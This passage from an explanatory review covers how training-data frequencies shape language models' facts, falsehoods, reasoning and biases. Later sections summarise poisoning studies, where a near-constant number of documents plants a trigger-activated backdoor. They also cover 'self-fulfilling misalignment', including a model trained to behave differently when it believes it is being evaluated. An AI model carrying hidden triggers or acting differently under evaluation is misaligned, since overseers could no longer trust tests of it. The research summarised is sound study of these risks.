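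Post-training can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.5, the penalty is 1 point and the same guess has an expected score of −0.99, so "I don't know" scores higher.

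Teaching a model the missing facts during post-training is risky. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information reduced false statements at first but increased them later.

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models three Wikipedia paragraphs found by a standard search method, accuracy rose for facts of every frequency, and most of all for rare ones. But the search method was slightly worse at finding passages about rare facts. *NanoKnow* found that nanochat made better use of a supplied passage when the answer appeared more often in its training data. If a search finds nothing useful, training on tests that reward guessing still encourages the model to guess.

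### Learning the form before the content

In the example above, the corpus contains 100 million sentences that give a birthday, all of which help teach the model the form of such a sentence. Only one of them gives the birthday of any particular obscure person. Since the value of storing something depends on how often it occurs, storing the sentence pattern is 100 million times as useful to the model as storing that person's date. Models therefore learn the form of factual statements long before they learn most of the content.

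A model can have a low average loss without having learned the facts that its training data states rarely. It can predict the stock phrases of a biography, for example, without knowing anything about the person, so Allen-Zhu and Li measured knowledge only on the tokens that carry it, such as names and dates.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the day and month as numbers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format. Its training data probably did little to teach it to express uncertainty about birthdays, because obituaries give obscure people's dates of birth with as much certainty as encyclopedias give Einstein's.

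## False and contradictory statements

A corpus can state some claims rarely, repeat false ones often, and contain both a claim and its contradiction. Under frequency matching, if 60% of the passages about a superstition endorse it, about 60% of a base model's continuations will too.

### Common misconceptions

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They called a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the training text. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller, although larger models did better on ordinary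 trivia questions in the same format. The largest GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, had the best result and was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

The test's design somewhat exaggerates how much less truthful larger models are. Lin and colleagues tried draft questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which puts it at a disadvantage against smaller GPT-3 models. Replies such as "No comment" also count as truthful, which favours small models that say little. Neither explains the whole trend, because it also appeared in model families that weren't used to select questions, and larger models also did worse when they only had to assign probabilities to ready-made answers. The models wrote their answers by always choosing the most probable next word, so a model that gives a superstition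 a 60% probability would repeat it every time. The test compares answers with the truth, and nobody counted how often each misconception appeared in the training data, so it can't show whether the models amplified them.

Later work found that truthfulness rises again beyond a certain model size, according to *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023). *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports a similar reversal on six of eleven tasks from a competition to find cases where larger models do worse.

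Newer models also score higher. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was truthful on 70% of the questions when the prompt stressed truthfulness. In *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b scored about 85% when it rewrote its answers using retrieved documents. Both models had gone through post-training, so these scores don't show whether base models still repeat misconceptions. The questions have also been public since 2021, and newer corpora may well include them with their answers. Scores from different years aren't always comparable either, because the test has changed. *DISCO* (2025) notes that its developers have cut it to 791 questions and now recommend a new format with two options, the best correct answer and the best incorrect one.

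The same DeepSeek model answered only 4% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, so its high score on misconceptions doesn't imply wide knowledge.

### Why comparing two answers misleads

The effects of truth and frequency can be separated only in a corpus where both are known. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small transformers from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to all problems of the same type used the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

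The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Suppose a problem has ten possible errors, and the model has learned that solutions are right half the time but can't predict which error will appear. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each error. The correct solution is ten times as probable as any single error, so the model appears to prefer the truth even though it has only matched frequencies. Adding more possible errors makes this apparent preference stronger.

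Krestnikov therefore compares the correct solution with all the possible errors together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

The sum includes every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written, an average of 12 per problem. Frequency matching now gives exactly 50%, regardless of the number of errors. The table shows the results for both corpora as percentages.

| Parameters | Random errors, share against all possible errors | Random errors, share against the one in the corpus | Random errors, comparisons won | Consistent false rule, share |
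|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

By the corrected measure, a model with 86 million parameters gives the correct solution 9 points more than frequency matching predicts. The older measures overstate this preference three- to fourfold. Comparing the correct solution only with the error found in the corpus gives an excess of 27.6 points, and counting the comparisons it wins gives 37.4. For smaller models, the older measures show a strong preference for the correct solution, while the corrected measure shows none.

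Small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% at 86 million parameters but 64.1% at 3.5 million. Misplaced probability on that scale could hide a small preference for truth. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct solution or a wrong one, the share was already 57.6% at 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

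The preference also persisted when errors outnumbered correct solutions. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the training frequencies would give the correct solution 20% of the probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. If the errors split the remaining 64% evenly, each has 16%. Always choosing the most probable solution would then produce the correct one every time, which is one way a model can outperform its sources.

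### Consistent errors

The correct solution had no advantage at any size over one that followed a consistent false rule. Its share was 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When the two solutions had the same length, its share was 46.7% to 49.3%. The fault in pairwise tests does not affect this result, because one rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

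When the false rule was more common than the truth, the models favoured it. With 60% of solutions false, a 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false, it did so in 90%. These percentages are shares of pairs, not probabilities the model assigned, so a model that matched the training frequencies exactly would favour the false solution in every pair once most solutions were false.

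Krestnikov's original explanation was compression. Training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to finding a short code for it. One correct rule covers thousands of problems, while random errors have to be stored one by one, so training should favour the correct rule. A consistent false rule is about as short as the true one, so training should favour neither.

The revised paper no longer treats this account as an established mechanism, although two experiments had seemed to support it. In the first, each error came from one of several false rules chosen at random. The correct solution won 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two, but its share against all the errors stayed at 48%. The second experiment used a single false rule that added an offset from a stored table to a product. A longer table makes the rule harder to compress, so the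 correct solution's share should have risen with the table's length. At 86 million parameters, it instead fell from 55.6% with one offset to 51.3% with 64.

The one-offset result is also an exception to the main finding. The error follows a single consistent rule, yet the correct solution's share stayed above half at every model size and was about 63% in the two smallest models. The rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that should matter. The claim that training never filters out a consistent error is therefore too strong.

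Another experiment suggests that predictability matters rather than length. It kept the same possible wrong answers but varied the method of choosing among them. In the version that was easiest for a model to learn, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets the corpus used. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, though not every version was run at every size.

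| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a formula that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By the sum of two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 96.4–99.0% |

The correct solution had less probability when the error was easier to predict from the problem. At 474 million parameters, it still had about 64% of the probability when compared only with the error that the digit selected. If the averages are treated as one typical problem, the correct solution had roughly 43% of the probability, the selected error 24%, and errors that the rule would never choose there 32%. A share below half therefore doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false system. They may have moved towards it or just become less confident in the correct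 answer, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

This evidence comes from formal mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones. The architecture may also matter, since a GPT-2-type model with 413 million parameters showed almost no preference for truth over random errors (51.2%). Krestnikov also tested Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models favoured the true paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so again they did not filter out a consistent falsehood. However, the false paragraphs were longer, and the test couldn't correct for that. With random replacements, a paragraph has too many possible false versions for the corrected measure to work.

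A false claim in ordinary text usually conflicts with other statements in the corpus, and these conflicts might help a model reject it. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the falsely solved problems to other kinds of task, the 3.5-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution in 71% of pairs, up from 47%. This result is suggestive, but it relies on the flawed pairwise measure. Coordinated text, such as state media, could avoid many of these conflicts by repeating a consistent account.

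### Cues about who is speaking

The maths corpora contain nothing that marks which solutions are right, but real documents contain many clues to whether their claims are true. A health agency's website and a conspiracy website differ in vocabulary and layout as well as in their claims about vaccines. If false claims make up 60% of all text on a subject but almost none of the text in encyclopedia articles about it, a model that matches these frequencies will continue the opening of an encyclopedia article with mostly true statements. A model can therefore learn to be accurate in one context and inaccurate in another without any general preference for truth.

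Joshi and colleagues argue that models group truthful sources into a truthful persona. If so, evidence that a speaker is truthful about one subject should make a model more likely to produce true statements about others. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on answers from TruthfulQA and tested it on other questions. Training on correct answers raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 74%, and training on false answers lowered it to 10%. The facts in the training questions did not help answer the test questions, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not improve the results.

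But the model may simply have learned to answer "no", which is often right on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. Training on true TruthfulQA answers raised truthfulness on a separate set of 83 misconceptions only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%, so some transfer did occur, but the evidence is much stronger for untruthfulness than for truthfulness.

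The researchers also found that a simple classifier could use the model's activations, before the model wrote anything, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier scored only about 65%, and some of its success may come from the wording of the questions.

A more controlled experiment used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and each simulated speaker had its own rate of using the true one. When the training data contained speakers who were truthful about nearly everything, a small transformer extended a truthful speaker's habit to an operator the speaker had never used. When each speaker was truthful about different operators, the model did not generalize in this way and gave false answers even for the most truthful new speaker. The model's activations contained both the true and the false answer, whoever was speaking. Fine-tuning for truthfulness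 might therefore only need to change which answer the model selects, which would explain why it can work with few examples.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a model can learn this distinction even without clues from style. Their training sequences contain two statements that are either both true or both false. If a share ρ of the sequences is true, recognising whether the first statement is true reduces the loss on the second by up to

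H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The entropy of a sequence's truth label is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a one-layer transformer learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. It had memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but its activations began to separate the two kinds of sequence only after about 7,500.

The behavior of Llama 3 8B, which was trained on real text, fits this account. Putting two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct ending 4.55 times less probable than putting two true ones there, so a probability of 60% would fall to about 13%. Adding the average difference between the model's activations on true and false statements to its activations tended to make the correct ending more probable again.

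It is less clear that false statements cluster in real corpora. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events, and found that two events from one article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether an event happened according to the article, so an accurate report that two companies did not merge contains a "certainly false" event. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often false claims occur together.

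### Learning which sources to trust

A document's source can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. One random tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers (the reliable tag), and another marked definitions that contradicted them. They then trained the model on new definitions with both tags but no questions. The model later answered questions in line with the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag.

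The tags had no meaning before the experiment, so the model must have learned the difference from the first stage of training. The effect was small, became noticeable at a billion parameters and grew with model size. But when the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model answered more accurately if the definition had a new tag than if it had the reliable one. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one.

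Models already have such preferences after ordinary pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two conflicting biographies of each of 1,000 invented people. The two biographies were in different styles, and each appeared in five versions. The model then gave newspaper-style facts a higher probability than novel-style ones in 63.9% of test pairs, and than social-media ones in 60.7%. It favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text in 59.5%. Each pair compares only two alternatives, so the baseline is 50% and the problem with pairwise tests doesn't arise. The preference for newspapers persisted when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, which rules out a simple match between training and test wording.

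The model seems to prefer some sources because they agree with the rest of the data. Li, Cao and colleagues added invented newspaper names to the biographies and varied how often other documents supported each group of newspapers. The model showed almost no preference when support was equal, but unequal support made it favour the newspapers that usually agreed with the majority, even about people whom no other document mentioned. Varying the support could also erase the model's preference for newspaper style over novels, or reverse it when novels had nine times as many supporting documents as newspapers. A model that learns preferences this way would also favour a consistent group of wrong sources if they dominated the corpus.

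Style is also a weak clue to reliability because anyone can imitate it. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a media-literacy test, notes that pretraining documents usually lack source information, so models must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features. Adding web domains to the training text, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested for rare facts, would provide a more direct clue. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that models favour the source with the better reputation when a prompt names the sources of conflicting claims, though their choices often differ from their stated preferences.

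A document can influence a model even if the model recognises it as doubtful. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many training documents as highly likely to be machine-written, but training on them still changed its answers to match the false claims they contained.

### New falsehoods and old knowledge

Further training on false statements can lead a model to contradict facts it has already learned. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false versions of 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the new text was false, 27–33% of the time when 50% was false, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more was false.

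About 30% of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the false version made up roughly 10% of answers when it made up 10% of the new text, and a little over 40% when it made up half. The answers therefore came close to matching the frequencies in the new text alone, even though the original corpus must have stated many of these facts correctly far more often. As in Biderman and colleagues' pronoun experiment, text seen late in training seems to have much more influence than its share of the total would suggest. Answers about familiar, concrete facts also changed more than answers about specialised ones. But the new text covered only these facts, so the experiment exaggerates the effect the same documents would have if a developer mixed them into an ordinary corpus.

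Contradictions in the training data can have no visible effect through most of a model's layers. *Where Knowledge Collides* compared a GPT-2 model trained on conflicting biographies with one trained on consistent ones. In both models, next-word predictions became steadily more certain up to the 40th of 48 layers. After that, the predictions of the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain as the second answer gained probability.

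Checking a model's direct answers can also miss part of what it learned from a false story. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models no longer gave the posts' inflated number of arrests but still said that people had been arrested for arson. The misleading wording led models to say this even in versions where the number stayed at 24. In a separate task where models used factual answers to make decisions, a correct answer did not guarantee a correct decision.

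The number of false documents can matter more than their share of the corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Creating a backdoor took nearly the same number of corrupt documents at every model size, although those documents made up a far smaller share of the largest corpus than of the smallest.

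This is compatible with frequency matching, which applies within each context. If a trigger appears only in the corrupt documents, they supply every example of what follows it, however large the rest of the corpus is. A false claim about a popular subject competes with many true statements in similar contexts, so its share of the corpus should matter more. On an obscure subject, there may be no true statements to compete with a few false documents.

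## Reasoning methods and reasoning errors

Besides making true or false statements, a worked solution to a problem demonstrates a method. It may also show the writer checking a result or abandoning an approach, and it may contain a common mistake. A model could learn any one of these without the others. Frequency matching is a less useful guide here than it is for facts, because a user's exact problem usually doesn't appear in the corpus, which leaves no distribution of recorded answers for the model to match.

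### Learning a method

The direct way to measure how much a document contributes to an answer is to remove it, train the model again and see what changes. Nobody can do this for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how the answer's log-probability would change if the document had slightly more weight in training:

influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L is the loss on document x. The gradient ∇ of a quantity is the direction of parameter change that increases it fastest, and H describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. A document scores highly if learning to predict it would also make the answer more probable.

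Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to factual questions and simple maths problems, such as two-step sums and finding the slope of a line. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths problems. For the larger model, which received more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30% and zero.

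For 13 of the 20 sums, the researchers found intermediate steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in documents that ranked below the top 500, so the maths answers weren't simply missing. The top documents often showed how to do the calculation instead. For slopes, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Questions that looked like the maths problems but needed no calculation mostly showed no such overlap, so similar wording doesn't explain most of the overlap.

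Competition for a model's limited capacity would produce the same pattern. Storing the method for a kind of sum reduces the loss on every sum of that kind, whereas storing one answer reduces it only when that sum recurs. No method produces people's birthdays, so the model has to store each one separately.

The 5 million documents are a sample of the corpus, so the maths answers could depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for sums with such small numbers. For the larger model, the top-ranked documents had a greater share of the total influence on maths problems than on factual questions, which fits the theory poorly but may be noise. The study also used only kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so it can't show what models rely on when a problem is hard for them.

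Code seems to matter for mathematical reasoning. When documents were ranked by how much they raised the probability of the maths answers, Stack Exchange documents were ten times as common near the top as expected by chance. But code was also over-represented at the bottom, among documents that made the answers less probable, so adding more code to a corpus may not help. Some procedural skill may not require ordinary text, since *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a light early phase of training on abstract, rule-based data improved later training on language, code and maths.

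In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data instead of pretraining data. Hard maths problems helped a model with both maths and programming, while easy programming tasks helped most with programming. The researchers tested this by replacing easy maths problems with hard ones, and hard programming tasks with easy ones, in a set of 17,000 examples. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on the new set, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and its score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%.

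The doubled maths score reflects only three more solved problems out of 30. The opposite replacement should have lowered the score, but it also raised it, to 13%. With a larger Qwen model, both replacements raised the score on the 2025 competition from 13.3% to 23.3%. The programming results fit the claim better, because the opposite replacement lowered the smaller model's score to 30.0%.

### Checking and backtracking

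Knowing a method isn't enough to solve a problem that needs trial and error. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four habits that help with such problems: verification (checking a result), backtracking (giving up an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). They trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

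The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Before this training, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed them more often than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

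The initial rate of a habit matters because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that occurs. Gandhi and colleagues sampled four attempts per problem. A model that backtracks in one attempt in ten will do so at least once on 34% of problems. If it backtracks in one attempt in a thousand, the share falls to 0.4%, and some of the attempts that backtrack will still fail.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama then did as well as Qwen. Fine-tuning on meaningless placeholder text of the same length gave no benefit, so longer answers alone don't explain the result. Solutions that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. When the solutions showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened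 verification and backtracking but weakened the other two.

Verification and backtracking were uncommon even in two web corpora selected for mathematics. One likely reason is that people usually publish the finished solution and leave out their failed attempts. A model that reproduces such text will seldom backtrack, even if the people who wrote it often backtracked while solving the problems.

Gandhi and colleagues then selected mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, had a Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama again matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. A control set of the same size and format, which the same Qwen model rewrote from pages with few of the habits, produced little improvement, so the format and the use of Qwen for rewriting can't explain the gain. The added text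 was tiny compared with an ordinary pretraining corpus, but it came at the end of pretraining, which probably increased its effect, as with the state media articles that Waight and colleagues added to Llama 2. All these tests used one game and small models.

Work on other tasks partly supports the value of these habits. Kou and colleagues found that backtracking in the fine-tuning data was especially helpful for maths, and subgoals for programming. When they removed passages that looked for another approach after reaching a correct answer, the score on a standard maths test fell from 77.2% to 73.8%, although this also left the model less text to learn from.

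*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models were less accurate in attempts where their reasoning changed course partway through. The changes didn't necessarily cause the errors, because a model may change course when an attempt is already going badly. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) report that reflection during an answer rarely changed the result, but training on text that contained reflection made a model's first attempt more accurate.

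### Strengthening old patterns or creating new ones

If reinforcement learning only strengthens patterns that a base model already has, pretraining sets a limit on what later training can achieve. Researchers test this by giving a model several attempts at each problem. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

averaged over problems. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of two problems, while its post-trained version has a 90% chance of solving one and no chance of solving the other. The post-trained version does better with one attempt (45% against 20%) but worse with twenty (50% against 99%).

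In a survey, Hu and colleagues summarise work by Yue and others in which base models caught up with their reinforcement-trained versions when both had many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made solutions already available to the base model more likely, without adding new ones. Other researchers found that models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not. To reconcile these findings, Hu and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning can combine basic skills into new solutions if earlier training has supplied those skills. They also cite evidence that base models already represent backtracking as a direction in their activations, and that post-training teaches them when to use it.

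*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the lost variety to the fine-tuning data. Worked solutions often use one approach without explaining why. In one experiment, small models had to follow a chain of definitions from a starting variable to a target, past a fork with only one correct branch. As training on correct solutions continued, success with one attempt rose, but success with many attempts rose and then fell. The models also became highly confident when they took the wrong branch. The decline disappeared when the solutions worked backwards from the target, which removed the choice at the fork, or when they gave a reason for each choice.

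Another experiment used maths problems with solutions half in prose and half in computer code. When each problem had only one kind of solution, the model's success rate over many attempts eventually fell sharply. When each problem had both kinds, it fell only slightly. The overall shares were the same, but frequency matching applies within each context. A model that recognises a training problem with only a code solution should give code all the probability, while one that has seen both kinds for that problem should split it evenly. A developer who wants a model to keep several approaches therefore needs to show them for the same problem, not just balance them across the corpus.

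Nguyen and colleagues recovered much of the lost variety by making the fine-tuned models start their answers with different probable first words, which generally worked better than raising the temperature. In models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, starting with "Okay" tended to produce long reasoning with backtracking, while "To" produced a short, direct solution, so a weak cue can determine which learned way of reasoning appears. The fine-tuning experiments used models with at most about a billion parameters, and the amount recovered may differ in larger ones.

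### Human-like biases

People also make systematic errors that a model could learn from their writing. In the framing effect, for example, a treatment with a 90% survival rate seems better than one with a 10% mortality rate. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether 32 such cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, three times on its own instruction data and three times on the other's. Each bias score compares a model's answers to a neutral question and to one designed to trigger the bias. Scores range from −1 to 1 and are positive when the model is biased in the same direction as people.

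Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Sorting the models into two groups by their scores alone almost reproduced the division between OLMo and T5. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

Pretraining affected the models' biases more than fine-tuning data did, but its effect was modest. The average distance between two models' scores was 1.18 if they shared pretraining and 1.33 if they didn't, a difference of 11%. For shared fine-tuning data, the difference was 4%. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed also changed some biases considerably.

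The study doesn't show that the models inherited these biases from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their corpora, and nobody measured how common the biases were in either corpus. The base models also showed little sign of some of the biases. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo's score fell from 0.04 before fine-tuning to −0.32 after, the opposite of the human bias, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning brings it out. Fine-tuning may instead have made the models' choices more concentrated, which can turn a slight preference into a large one.

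### Errors that favour common answers

Some reasoning errors follow more directly from frequencies in text. In a test described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 but only 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because writers use the number 30 more often. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable.

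Bayes' rule shows how such errors arise:

P(answer | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | answer) · P(answer)

Suppose a list has 29 items, and a model's imperfect count fits 29 three times as well as 30, but 30 is ten times as common in text. The model should favor 30 over 29 by 10 to 3, which gives 30 a probability of 77%. Relying on how common an answer is makes sense for predicting ambiguous text, but here it overrides a count that pointed to the right answer. A model that counted perfectly would not be affected, because only one answer would fit the evidence.

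Better reasoning should therefore reduce these errors. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested this on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But it did almost as well on rare versions of tasks as on common ones. It scored 99.9% when forming acronyms from the second letter of each word and 100% on ordinary acronyms, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. When McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder, o1-preview did worse at sorting in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

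Later results show a similar weakness when familiar facts are altered. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compared models' answers from ordinary tables and tables with altered facts. When reading a single cell, GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both, and Qwen3.5-9B lost only 1.64 points on the altered tables. Losses were much larger when questions required combining tables or longer reasoning. Stronger models lost less accuracy, but they still lost some. Explicit instructions can help with unfamiliar procedures. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) improved cipher decoding by generating prompts that describe the steps, with the largest gains on less common letter shifts.

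### Outperforming the people in the data

A model can also make fewer errors than any of the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of online chess games between players rated no higher than a set limit. The models learned to predict the text of the games and received no rules, board positions or player ratings. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at around 1500 when sampled at a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable move.

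Copying the players' frequencies exactly could not have produced this. If k players contribute equally to the data, a model that matches their moves has the distribution

f(move) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(move)

The model's expected result in any set of positions is the average of the players' results, so it can't exceed the best player's. A low temperature changes this by turning the average into a majority vote. Suppose the players choose the best move in a position 40% of the time. The table shows how often the model chooses that move when the players' mistakes are scattered across different moves and when they all make the same mistake.

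| Players' choices | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move 40%, six different mistakes 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Best move 40%, one shared mistake 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

When players choose a wrong move 60% of the time, the best move still gets the most votes if their mistakes are spread across many different moves, but it loses if they all make the same mistake. Random and consistent errors in Krestnikov's maths corpora differ in the same way.

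Voting can also combine different skills. For example, five players might each know the best move in a different fifth of all positions and choose at random from ten moves in the rest. Each player then finds the best move 28% of the time. In every position, the best move gets 28% of the vote, because one player knows it and the others sometimes pick it by chance, while each other move gets 8%. Greedy choice therefore finds the best move every time.

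The chess results broadly fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, as expected if it mainly prevented occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' choices were less varied, so there were fewer scattered errors to cancel out. Their data supports this, though they could measure variety only in common positions. Most positions are unique after about 15 moves, so the model must also recognise which ones call for similar moves.

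Cognitive biases are likely to behave more like the shared mistake in the table. If a question's framing leads most people to the same wrong answer, a lower temperature makes the model give that answer more often. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors by lowering the temperature isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a move for winning even if few players would have chosen it.

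## Descriptions of how AI systems behave

Web corpora contain science fiction, news reports and safety research in which AI systems deceive people, seize power or resist shutdown. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If the model then predicts how such a system would act, as pretraining trained it to do for any character, it can behave as those texts describe. Researchers call the harmful version of this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system acts against the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve.

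### From a statement to a behaviour

Marks and colleagues cite two experiments in which models acted on a description of a behaviour without seeing examples of it. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when a prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

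The training objective plausibly explains this. Corpora contain both statements about people and those people's own words, and a model predicts the words better if it connects them to the statements. It may then make the same connection for an invented assistant. But Pangolin had one harmless habit and no conflicting descriptions, whereas a web corpus describes AI systems in many incompatible ways.

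### Adding and removing text about AI

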